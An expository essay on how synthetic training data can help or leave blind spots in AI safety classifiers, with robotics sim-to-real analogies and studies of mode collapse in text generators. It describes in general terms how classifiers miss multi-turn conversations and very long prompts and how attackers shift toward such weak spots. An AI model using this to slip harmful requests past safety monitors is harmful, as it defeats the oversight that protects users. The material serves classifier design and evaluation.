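# When synthetic data helps safety classifiers and when it entrenches blind spots

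## Safety classifiers, synthetic data and blind spots

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation as harmful or acceptable. Companies that run chatbots place one beside the main language model and use its label to block a message, cut off a reply or send the conversation for a closer check. Developers often train these classifiers on synthetic data, meaning examples written by a language model, because real examples of rare or dangerous behaviour are hard to collect. The classifier can do well on real traffic if the synthetic examples resemble it, but may fail on inputs that the examples omit or distort, and its test score may not reveal the failure.

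### What the models take in and put out

The simplest safety classifier takes in text and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. Many current classifiers are themselves language models, called guard models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that takes in an instruction, a safety policy and the conversation. It outputs a verdict (safe, controversial or unsafe), the category of harm and, for replies, whether the reply was a refusal. A variant gives a verdict at every token (a word fragment, the unit in which language models read and write), so an operator can stop a harmful reply midway.

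OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that traditional classifiers are not given the safety policy itself. They infer it from examples that people have sorted into safe and unsafe, so any gap in the examples carries over to the rule they learn. OpenAI's alternative takes the policy as input each time it classifies content, but the company concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it.

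An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model instead of its text. As the model processes a conversation, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. A linear probe takes these lists from one layer, multiplies them by learned weights and averages the result over the conversation:

score = σ( b + (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ )

Here xⱼ is the list for token j, n is the number of tokens, w and b are the values the probe learns, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The main model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that probes need about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

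A reward model scores a reply to a prompt. Developers use the scores to train a language model to give higher-scoring replies, or to select higher-scoring replies from those it produces. They usually train the reward model on preference pairs, which are two replies to the same prompt with the better one marked. A single score combines several qualities. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, note that a fluent reply that misstates its source can get a low score for the wrong reason. The distinction between reward models and safety classifiers is also loose. The Qwen Team, for example, also used its guard model as a reward signal in training.

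### Why developers generate their examples

Harmful messages are rare in real traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the lower rate, a team would have to read about ten million randomly drawn messages to find a thousand examples. Harmful replies also become rarer as models improve. Deshpande and colleagues call this a paradox, because successful safety training leaves fewer failures on which to train the next detector. People must then label the examples, and *Fence* (2026), which presents a method for building small guard models, says that human annotation at the necessary scale is often infeasible. For comparison, the dataset compiled for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard model trained on generated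 text, has 1,259,451 records.

Companies are also wary of training on real conversations because they contain private information such as medical details, names and addresses. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) avoided customer traffic even for their harmless examples, which they collected from outside contractors.

A company that forbids something new also has no past examples labelled under the new rule. When the rules change, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic edit a written list of them and have a language model generate new examples from it. Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025), at the bank Capital One, observe in *GRAID* that public datasets miss attacks specific to one company's product, some of which look innocent elsewhere.

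### From a prompt to a working classifier

A developer first prompts the generator, the language model that writes the examples. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) print a prompt they used at Apple. They ask the generator for one hypothetical request to a music service that contains self-harm, and give it two seed examples, including a request for songs "for when everything feels pointless and empty". The generator returns a new, similar request. The developer repeats this thousands of times, varying topic, tone, language and length.

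Each example needs a label, which often comes from the prompt used to generate it. If the developer asked a model for a harmful request, the output is labelled harmful. Ilin and colleagues treat these as weak labels that need checking before use. The checker is commonly a judge, a model that labels or ranks examples in place of a human. The Qwen Team had several models vote and used a small hand-labelled set as a reference.

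The next step is filtering. McKenzie and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate on a scale of 1 to 10 how much was at stake in each example and how confident it was in that rating, then discarded examples with middling ratings or low confidence. Generators also refuse some requests, and a refusal labeled as a harmful prompt is bad training data. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports removing 12 refusals from one batch and keeping 272 examples.

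A classifier trained only on harmful examples would learn to flag anything on a sensitive subject. Developers therefore add hard negatives, which are acceptable examples that closely resemble harmful ones. The Qwen Team pairs a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake, so that the word "make" doesn't predict harm. Harmless prompts written to be borderline make up 48% of the records in HaloGuard's data, and harmful prompts make up 35%. For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), 74 language models wrote matched pairs of risky and harmless text.

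Training then adjusts the classifier's parameters until its scores are close to 1 on harmful examples and close to 0 on acceptable ones. The developer also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose their threshold using validation data, which is kept out of training, and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

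After that, the classifier goes live and runs on the deployment distribution, which is the real inputs in their real proportions. It may work in stages. Anthropic's production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a linear probe first and heavier classifiers second, and the developers measured its refusal rate on the first week of real traffic.

### Counting errors

Later sections use a handful of measures:

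- The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier misses. Recall is the share it catches, so the two add up to 1.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable inputs that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P+R), and is high only when both are.
- AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1.

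Precision measured on a balanced test set can be misleading when harmful messages are rare in practice. Suppose 500 of a million messages (0.05%) are harmful, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 450 harmful messages but also flags 9,995 harmless ones, so its precision is about 4%. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. On a test set that is half harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of about 99%.

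Developers often fix a low false positive rate and measure recall at that rate. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even when recall at that rate is poor. The preferred probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

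### Three faults in generated data

Real inputs can be grouped into kinds that share a situation and a form, such as multi-turn medical conversations or requests for code with a long file attached. Synthetic data can omit a kind, misrepresent it or mislabel it.

A **coverage gap** is a kind of real input that the generator rarely or never produces. The classifier gets little or no direct training on it and has to extrapolate from other kinds. Judging by the classifier's outputs alone, a coverage gap is hard to distinguish from other causes of low recall. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of the harmful medical questions tested, while two guard models blocked more than 98%. The paper's explanation is that the service's training data did not cover well-disguised medical requests. That may be right, but the service also flagged almost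 no harmless questions, and a high threshold for flagging would produce both results.

A **reality gap** is a systematic difference between generated examples and real ones. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for high-stakes messages, the messages relied too much on particular words to signal the stakes. A classifier could score well on such data by spotting those words, yet miss a frightened user who writes plainly. The researchers changed their procedure to generate situations first and then messages. Roboticists had the same problem with simulators, and one response was domain randomization, which means training in many randomly varied simulations so that the real world looks like one more variation. Synthetic data can also narrow an existing mismatch between training and test data. Most of the training text for *Baszta* was declarative, while the test prompts were commands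 ("Write how..."), so its developers generated harmful prompts in the imperative.

A **wrong label** marks a harmful example as acceptable or an acceptable one as harmful. Ilin and colleagues produced many wrong labels by accident when they rewarded a generator for writing examples that were difficult for their classifier. The generator soon wrote unsafe text for safe prompts and safe text for unsafe ones, and these examples were difficult because their labels were wrong.

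These faults need different checks. A judge that reads one example at a time can catch a wrong label and perhaps a stilted phrase, but it can't detect that examples are missing. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026), on classifying patents, found that a judge's average score for a generator's output correlated only weakly (0.24) with the accuracy of the classifier trained on it. The paper notes that a set of faithful but near-identical documents would pass such an inspection and train a weak classifier. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026), which grades synthetic data for testing AI agents, measures validity, fidelity and diversity separately and concludes that no single metric is enough. Those three measures roughly match the three faults.

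The remedies also differ. Adding more examples of the kinds already in the data (depth) does not close a coverage gap, which requires adding new kinds (breadth).

### How an average hides a blind spot

A blind spot is a kind of input on which a trained classifier errs far more often than average. A coverage gap in the training data does not always cause a blind spot in the classifier, because what the classifier learns from one kind of input can carry over to similar kinds. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, found that this transfer was almost complete for some concepts and much weaker for others.

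What a blind spot does to the headline score is a matter of arithmetic. Overall recall is the sum, over kinds, of each kind's share of harmful traffic times the recall on that kind:

R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₖrₖ

Suppose that a chatbot's harmful traffic has four kinds, with these invented figures:

| Kind | Share of harmful traffic | Recall | Caught per 1,000 | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
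| Direct requests | 60% | 95% | 570 | 30 |
| Role-play | 25% | 92% | 230 | 20 |
| Requests inside code | 10% | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Slow multi-turn conversations | 5% | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| All | 100% | 90% | 900 | 100 |

Overall recall is 90%, but multi-turn conversations account for 40% of the misses and only 5% of the traffic. If the developer's test set contains no multi-turn conversations, the reported recall rises to 890 out of 950, or about 94%. This omission is easy to make because a developer who builds the test set with the same generator as the training data will tend to leave out the same kinds of conversations.

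Suppose the developer improves the classifier on direct requests, role-play and code until it catches every example. The test without multi-turn conversations then reports 100% recall, but true recall is 96% because the classifier still catches only one multi-turn conversation in five. Raising multi-turn recall from 20% to 90% instead would increase overall recall by only 3.5 points, so a developer who sets priorities by overall recall has reason to address this blind spot last.

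These figures assume that each kind of conversation keeps a fixed share of harmful traffic, but attackers change the shares. People who want harmful answers try things until something works, then repeat it and tell others. Recall can therefore fall without any change to the classifier. If multi-turn conversations grow to half of harmful traffic while the other kinds shrink in proportion, the original classifier's recall drops to about 57%. If every attacker switches to multi-turn conversations, it drops to 20%.

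Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report a real case much like this. One of their probes, trained without long inputs, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts. Adding long inputs to the training data cut the miss rate on very long prompts to 1.3%. The researchers had left them out because including them multiplied the cost of training by 22. The gap therefore didn't come from a synthetic data generator, but the probe behaved as one would expect with a coverage gap. Their combined error score, which gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, fell only from 3.5% to 2.4%.

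Medical researchers had named this problem "hidden stratification" some years earlier. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) showed that an overall score can conceal large differences between subclasses of the same diagnosis. The direct remedy is to report recall for each kind of example, but a low figure for one kind still needs interpreting. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B has a mean F1 of 0.56 over seven categories of harm, with scores ranging from 0.38 to 0.78. Llama Guard and much smaller models did badly on the same three categories, which the paper takes as a sign that the category definitions are at fault. A breakdown also covers only the kinds that somebody thought to list, and a developer who never thought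 to generate multi-turn conversations is unlikely to have listed them.

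## What robotics learned from training in simulation

Roboticists have trained on artificial examples since at least the 1990s, and they can check the results by physical measurement. They use simulators because real trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, and developers of safety classifiers generate text for much the same reasons. A simulator also supplies a correct label with every example, because a program that draws a block on a table has to specify the block's exact position. The robotics experiments yield several predictions about generated text, though the comparison between the two fields is weak in places.

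### Where simulators go wrong

A robot's policy is the function that turns sensor readings into motor commands. A policy trained in simulation usually does worse on the real robot. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a review of the field, separate the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well one policy does in simulation and in reality:

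G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

Here J is the expected total reward of policy π. A large reality gap does not necessarily produce a large performance gap. For example, a policy that does not use colour will perform just as well if the simulated table is the wrong colour.

Some of the reality gap comes from physics that the simulator omits. Most simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate. Few model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and leaves the motors with less torque than in simulation. Simulators also use inaccurate values for the physics they include, because friction and mass are hard to measure and friction changes as parts wear. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) points out that simulators often underestimate friction, so the trained policy may send commands too weak to get the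 robot moving.

Simulated sensors and motors also differ from real ones. Simulators often add random noise of a fixed size to sensor readings, whereas a real depth camera's errors vary with distance and its images have holes at the edges of objects. Real motors respond late, and the manufacturer's firmware may filter commands in ways that a general-purpose simulator doesn't reproduce.

Training can make all of this worse, because it reinforces any behaviour that scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because of a modelling error. A classifier has the same problem if it detects high stakes by looking for the words GPT-4o uses most often to convey them.

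### Domain randomization step by step

Building a more accurate simulator helps, but Muratore and colleagues report a consensus that accuracy alone will not close the gap between simulation and reality. Domain randomization starts from an inaccurate simulator and varies it. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) describes using it to train a network that estimates the coordinates of an object on a table from one webcam image.

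The developer first chooses which parameters to vary. Tobin and colleagues varied the number and shape of other objects on the table, the position and texture of every object, the textures of the surroundings, the camera, the lights and the image noise. Muratore and colleagues advise starting with a few parameters known to matter, because the work of evaluating a policy on every combination grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

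The next step is choosing how widely to vary the simulation, which takes some judgement because too little noise makes randomization pointless and too much makes learning fail. Tobin and colleagues placed the simulated camera anywhere in a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box around its approximate real position. They gave each surface a random colour, gradient or checker pattern, with no attempt at realism.

The program then samples a value for each parameter, usually once per episode (one attempt at the task). Muratore and colleagues explain why with a stack of cubes. If the program changed the cubes' size partway through an episode, the cubes would overlap or separate, and the policy would learn from movements that no physical force had caused.

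Training looks for the policy with the best average result over these samples:

J(θ) = E[ J(θ, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

θ stands for the values that training adjusts, ξ for one sample of the simulator's parameters, and p for the distribution the developer chose. Finally, the developer puts the policy on the real robot without training it on any real data.

The networks of Tobin and colleagues had an average location error of about 1.5 cm on 480 real images of eight geometric objects. This was at least three times the error in simulation, which was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, but still small enough for the networks to be useful. A robot guided by two of them picked up the right object from a cluttered table in 38 of 40 attempts.

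### What breadth achieved

Tobin and colleagues also tested which kinds of variation mattered. With the number of training images fixed at 10,000, real-world accuracy fell sharply when they used fewer than 1,000 different textures. With 1,000 textures, 10,000 images gave about the same accuracy as 1,000 images, so adding images with new object positions but no new textures barely improved accuracy. This is an early case of breadth mattering more than depth, although they limit this conclusion to small datasets.

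In another test, they created a blind spot on purpose by removing distractors (other objects on the table) from the training images. When the target stood alone on the real table, the average error rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm. When other objects stood around it, the error rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Testing only with the target alone would have shown almost no difference between the networks trained with and without distractors.

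The largest experiment on breadth is *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), in which OpenAI replaced manually chosen parameter ranges with an algorithm that widens them during training. The algorithm begins with a single simulation based on measurements of the real hand. It then repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, samples the others, and records how well the policy does. It moves that edge outward if the average result is above an upper threshold, and inward if it is below a lower one.

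The researchers measured breadth by the average logarithm of the widths of the d ranges:

H = (1/d) · Σ log(upperᵢ − lowerᵢ)

When H increases by 1, the geometric mean of the ranges' widths is multiplied by about 2.7. Each policy had to turn a block to a series of target orientations, and its score was the number of consecutive successes, up to 50. Each policy had 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the real hand.

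| Training ranges | Breadth H | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, XXL | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policies in the table differ in training as well as in breadth. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of one training run after 0.6, 4.4 and 13.8 days, and the last two in the table trained for longer with more computing power. The fair comparison is between the policy trained on hand-picked ranges and the large policy trained on automatic ranges, because they had the same training time and settings apart from the ranges. On the real hand, the large policy did about five times as well, though ten trials each is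 a small sample.

The same two policies rank in the opposite order in simulation. The simulated test used the hand-picked ranges, so it favoured the policy trained on them. A safety classifier has the same advantage when its developer tests it on text from the generator that produced its training data.

Transfer can also stop working when the real system changes. An earlier OpenAI policy for the same task averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again after modifying the hardware and its surroundings.

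The vision network that located the Rubik's cube needed randomization to work on real images. Without it, the average error in the cube's orientation was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With it, the error rose to 6.5° in simulation but fell to 7.8° on real images.

### Variation against realism

Tobin and colleagues succeeded with textures unlike anything on a real table, which raised the question of whether realism matters. Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, tested this on car detection in KITTI, a set of real photographs taken from a moving car. They generated 100,000 almost cartoonish images by placing 3D car models at random in front of random photographs, with random textures, lights and floating geometric shapes. They compared these with Virtual KITTI, 2,500 images that other researchers had built to resemble the KITTI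 scenes as closely as possible.

The detectors were scored on average precision, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall on a scale up to 100. Two of the three scored higher when trained on the random images than on Virtual KITTI, by 71.5 to 64.6 and by 46.3 to 36.1. The best detector scored slightly higher with Virtual KITTI, by 79.7 to 78.1. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because the random set was forty times as large. Tremblay and colleagues defend the unequal sizes by arguing that random images cost almost nothing to make, which is a fair point about budgets.

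Alghonaim and Johns (2020), in *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, held the number of images at 30,000 and changed only the rendering quality, in eight steps. The average error in an object's position across the image fell from 4.37 cm at the lowest quality to 0.53 cm at the highest. Most of the improvement came from adding directional lights, which alone cut the error to 1.44 cm. Better shadows and smoother edges brought smaller gains. High-quality images took about three times as long to render, but with total rendering time fixed, making a quarter of the images high-quality still cut the error substantially. Increasing the share beyond a quarter produced no clear trend.

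*Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) compares high-quality textures with patterns generated by an algorithm, and finds the high-quality textures much more effective for locating a cube in real scenes. Those textures were also more varied, so the comparison can't separate the effect of quality from that of variety.

These results are consistent if realism matters for the features the network uses. Shadows and lighting help show where an object is, so rendering them unrealistically makes the network less accurate. The table's colour carries no information about the object's position, so varying it widely helps by training the network to ignore it.

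### The plateau, and what real data adds

Simulated images are easy to produce by the million, but Tremblay and colleagues found that performance stopped improving after about 10,000 images if the network had already been trained on real photographs of other things, and after about 50,000 if it started from random values.

A simple formula describes a curve of this shape:

error(n) = a · n^(−α) + C

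Here n is the number of synthetic examples, a and α set how fast the error falls, and C is the error that remains however many examples the developer adds. With invented values of a = 2, α = 0.5 and C = 0.10, the error is 30% at 100 examples, 12% at 10,000 and 10.2% at a million, so the last 990,000 examples reduce it by less than two points. The formula is an idealization that these experiments don't establish, but it is useful for thinking about plateaus. Learning curves for some activation probes trained on generated text also plateau.

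In car detection, the plateau was below the limit of what the network could do. When Tremblay and colleagues took the best detector trained on random images and continued training it on 6,000 real KITTI images, its score rose from 78.1 to 98.5. Real images alone gave about 96, and Virtual KITTI followed by real images gave about 97. So most of the remaining error came from the synthetic data, but that data was still useful as a first stage. All these scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers stopped training when performance on the test set levelled off and reported the best result.

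Training only in simulation can work better than training on real images when there are fewer real images. In *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation*, a network trained only in simulation located a cube more accurately than one trained on 750 real images.

Real data also has to resemble the scenes where the detector will be used. In one test, real photographs of the wrong kind of scene were less useful than synthetic images with enough variety. A detector trained on COCO, a large collection of real photographs that includes cars, scored 56.1 on KITTI. Further training on Tremblay and colleagues' random synthetic images raised its score to 83.7.

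Detectors trained on the random images had lower precision than those trained on Virtual KITTI at high recall, where a detector has to find the difficult cars too. Tremblay and colleagues suspect that this is because their program scattered cars at random and never produced a row of parked ones, which would be a coverage gap. A follow-up, *Structured Domain Randomization* (2018), placed objects according to context and reported better vehicle detection on KITTI than other synthetic datasets had achieved, and better than real data from a different domain.

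### A bound on the loss from transfer

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, asked when the method is guaranteed to work. Their basic model has M simulated environments. The real environment is one of them, but nobody knows which. Training finds the policy with the highest average reward over all M. The loss from transfer is the best reward achievable in the real environment minus this policy's reward there.

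Let H now stand for the number of steps in the task, and suppose that from any state the robot can reach any other in at most D steps on average. The loss could be as large as H. Chen and colleagues prove that it is at most of the order of

D · √( M³ · H · log(MH) )

Because the total loss grows with the square root of the task length H, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. The paper also proves that in the worst case no policy can avoid a loss of the order of √(DMH).

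One step of the proof is useful elsewhere. Suppose some policy loses at most C in each of the M environments. The trained policy has the lowest average loss, so its average is also at most C and its total loss is at most M · C. Because no loss can be negative, its loss in any single environment is also at most M · C.

The rest of the proof constructs a policy with a small C. Such a policy needs memory because it has to learn which environment it is in from what has happened so far and act accordingly. Without memory, a policy's loss grows in proportion to H in the worst case.

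The robot hand behaved in line with this. Akkaya and colleagues gave its policy a memory and ran 10,000 simulated trials of flipping the cube. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took around 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped the memory partway through, the delay came back and then faded again. They also trained a small network to predict the cube's size from the memory, much as an activation probe is trained on a language model's activations. A few seconds into a trial, the network could predict whether the cube was larger than average with over 80% accuracy, although nobody had trained the policy to store the cube's size.

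Real parameters such as friction take a continuous range of values, so M is infinite, and Chen and colleagues replace it with the probability that a random sample lands close to the real environment. The main term of the bound is divided by this probability, so the guarantee is weak when samples near reality are rare. If a developer doubles the width of ten ranges that already included the real values, the probability of a sample near reality falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

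Setting ranges too wide can also make the policy with the best average a poor compromise. A robot trained mostly on very slippery cups would grip every cup hard if it couldn't tell how slippery each one was. Wide ranges slow down learning too. Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch with ranges fixed at four widths, and training took longer with wider ranges. Widening the ranges gradually was faster than using any of the four fixed widths.

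The bound is only an upper limit on the loss, so it doesn't contradict the table above, where wider ranges kept helping. The researchers also didn't know where reality lay, and widening a range that misses the real value can bring that value inside it. Further widening dilutes the useful samples only after that point.

### Effects that no parameter represents

The guarantee holds only if the simulated set includes the real environment. If the simulator has no battery model, no choice of friction and mass exactly reproduces the effect of a drop in voltage, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and running the simulator for longer doesn't fix this.

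A policy can sometimes work under conditions that were not in its training. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the robot hand, tied fingers together and prodded the cube with a toy giraffe, none of which the training had included. The policy still completed several rotations and flips under each condition. The researchers didn't measure how much performance dropped, so the tests show only some tolerance. They had also added random disturbances to the simulation to represent effects they could not model.

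Alghonaim and Johns found limits to such tolerance. Their best networks handled cups, books and candles that had not appeared in training, but failed in very dark or extremely cluttered scenes and when another object had the same colour as the target. The last failure resembles a missed hard negative. If the other objects' colours are random, they will seldom closely match the target's colour in training.

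Current practice combines randomization with real measurements. Aljalbout and colleagues describe randomization as one of the most popular methods in the field and say it contributed to some of robotics' best-known results, including drones that race at the level of human champions. They recommend modeling everything relevant to the task, making the simulator as accurate as possible, training in a way that tolerates the remaining gap between simulation and reality, testing on the real robot, then adjusting the simulator and retraining. Some teams use real data to set the randomization ranges, and others mix real and simulated examples in training. Transfer without real training data is still possible, as originally promised, but developers still need to run real tests.

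The review also recommends checking how well simulated scores predict real ones by calculating their correlation across several policies. For the six policies in the table above, the correlation is about 0.67. Although this is fairly high, simulation still ranked the hand-picked ranges above the large automatic ones.

### Predictions for generated text

Four predictions carry over to classifiers trained on generated text:

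1. New kinds of example will keep helping after more examples of the same kinds have stopped helping, as with textures.
2. Leaving a kind out of the training data will cause large errors on that kind and little change elsewhere, as with distractors.
3. Accuracy on real inputs will level off as the generated data grows, and real examples from the deployment distribution will raise it further.
4. Scores on generated test data will overstate real accuracy and will sometimes rank two classifiers in the wrong order.

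The short argument from Chen and colleagues' proof also applies to safety classifiers. Suppose some classifier has an error rate of at most C on every kind of input, and training finds the classifier with the lowest average error on the generated data. If a kind makes up a share s of that data, the trained classifier's error on it is at most C/s. With C at 1%, the limit is 20% for a kind with a 5% share. For a kind with a 0.5% share, it is 200%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%. This assumes that the generated examples of each kind match the real ones and have correct labels. The part of the theory that relies on memory is less relevant, because a classifier that judges each text once has no earlier attempts to learn from.

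The comparison is weakest at the first step of domain randomization, because a text generator has no equivalent of a simulator's list of parameters with units, where a developer can set friction to any value in a range. Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, faced the same problem with simulators that are themselves neural networks. They switched off random parts of the network so that each combination acted as a different environment, and reported better transfer than earlier methods in two video games. They also had to train the simulator with parts switched off, because otherwise the randomization changed the task.

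Developers of classifiers instead vary the prompt, for example by changing the topic, tone or supposed author. They can also transform finished texts by rule, which is closer to adjusting a simulator setting. With either method, they don't know whether the range of variation includes the real inputs. But a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, so its output may start closer to reality than a simulated table with a checker pattern does.

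Labels are also harder to keep correct when varying text than when varying a simulated scene. Moving a simulated lamp doesn't move the block, so the label for the block's position stays correct. Changing a few words in a request can turn it from harmless to harmful, so the more freely a developer varies the text, the more labels need checking. Random labeling errors may partly cancel out over many examples, but if the generator consistently misapplies the rule, more data only trains the classifier to make the same mistake.

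Finally, domain randomization aims for good average performance across conditions, such as friction, that don't adapt to the policy's weaknesses, but attackers look for a classifier's weaknesses. Some roboticists train against an adversary, a second policy that learns to push the robot off balance. That adversary can use only the forces its designers gave it, whereas a person attacking a classifier can enter any text.

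## What language models leave out when they write training examples

A text generator has no list of parameters to inspect, so developers have to measure what it writes to learn what it leaves out. Researchers who have done this trace missing examples to several causes, each of which needs a different remedy. The generator may repeat itself, refuse or soften harmful requests, write only about what the prompt names, or lack the knowledge to write a realistic example.

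### Repetition after instruction tuning

Developers first train a language model to continue text from a huge collection of documents, which produces a base model. They then train the base model to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer. Most generators are these instruction-tuned models. When a request has many good answers, they often return the same few, a tendency known as mode collapse.

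*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B by having each write messages for Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. Each prompt contained three examples, and the model chose which of 20 newsgroups its message belonged to. In 500 messages, the base model covered 19 groups, missing only one about religion. The instruction-tuned model missed at least six. The paper reports that it covered 14 groups in the text, but 60%, which would be 12, in a figure caption.

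Chance can't easily explain this. If a model picked a certain group once in every 100 messages on average, the probability of it never picking that group in 500 messages would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A lack of knowledge is also an unlikely explanation, because the instruction-tuned model was built from the base model, which could write for nearly all the groups. Generating more messages is a slow remedy. If the model picks a group once in 1,000 messages, a developer needs about 3,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

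Zhu and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning the generated texts were to one another, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. The base model's texts were more varied than the instruction-tuned model's in three of four tasks. For emails, the average similarity was 0.35 for the base model and 0.45 for the instruction-tuned one. The exception was coding questions, where the base model copied phrases from the examples in its prompt.

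They then tried to get more variety out of GPT-4o by changing the prompt. Giving it a different persona each time didn't reduce the similarity between emails (0.580, against 0.574 without personas). It lowered similarity between maths problems from 0.427 to 0.308, but mostly by changing incidental details of the story in each problem. The paper concludes that prompting can't close the gap with base models, but in its own results, asking for several different emails in a single reply lowered similarity to 0.363, close to the base model's 0.35.

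Base models write worse examples than instruction-tuned models. In *BARE*, a base model writes a draft and an instruction-tuned model corrects it. A small model trained on 1,000 maths problems from the instruction-tuned model alone got 17.8% of test questions right. It got 22.4% when trained on problems from the base model, and 29.8% when trained on corrected drafts.

The same habit appears in models from different developers. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave each of four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times per version. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained the word "lighthouse", and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as it does in recent English novels.

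Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source in the public training data of OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's model. Of the 78,958 stories used after the initial training, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the first stage, where the model imitates example replies, 8.0% in preference training and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. They suspect that the later stages steer the model away from copyrighted characters and adult content and towards the blandest stories it has seen, but they have not tested this. If they are right, the effect would be worse for safety data than for fiction, because safety data has to include the content that this training discourages.

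Some narrowing happens even without instruction tuning. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) prompted three model families with openings of three to five tokens from their training text and compared the models' continuations with the real ones. They measured diversity as the effective number of distinguishable continuations, which was 339 in OLMo's training data and 297 when OLMo sampled each token according to its own probabilities. It fell to 219 when OLMo always chose the most likely token. Pythia and GPT-Neo, two older families without instruction tuning, were about 8% less diverse than their training data when sampled by probability. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so the experiment can't show whether models leave out whole kinds of document.

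### Models that vary too much

Mode collapse is not universal. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent answers to the same question match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate:

R = C(model) / C(people)

A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means that it varies more. The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models on questions from three large opinion surveys, asking each model to answer as a member of a given demographic group. Three models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. For solutions to programming problems, which they compared by code structure, the medians ran from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Gemma models too uniform and both Qwen models too varied.

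Their explanation starts from a thought experiment in which a developer fine-tunes the same model many times, each time on a different sample of human answers. The expected ratio is then

E[R] = 1 + ( variance + squared bias + 2 · p·b ) / C(people)

Here p is the list of true probabilities of the answers, and b is the bias, the average fitted probabilities minus the true ones. The variance is how much the fitted probabilities differ from run to run.

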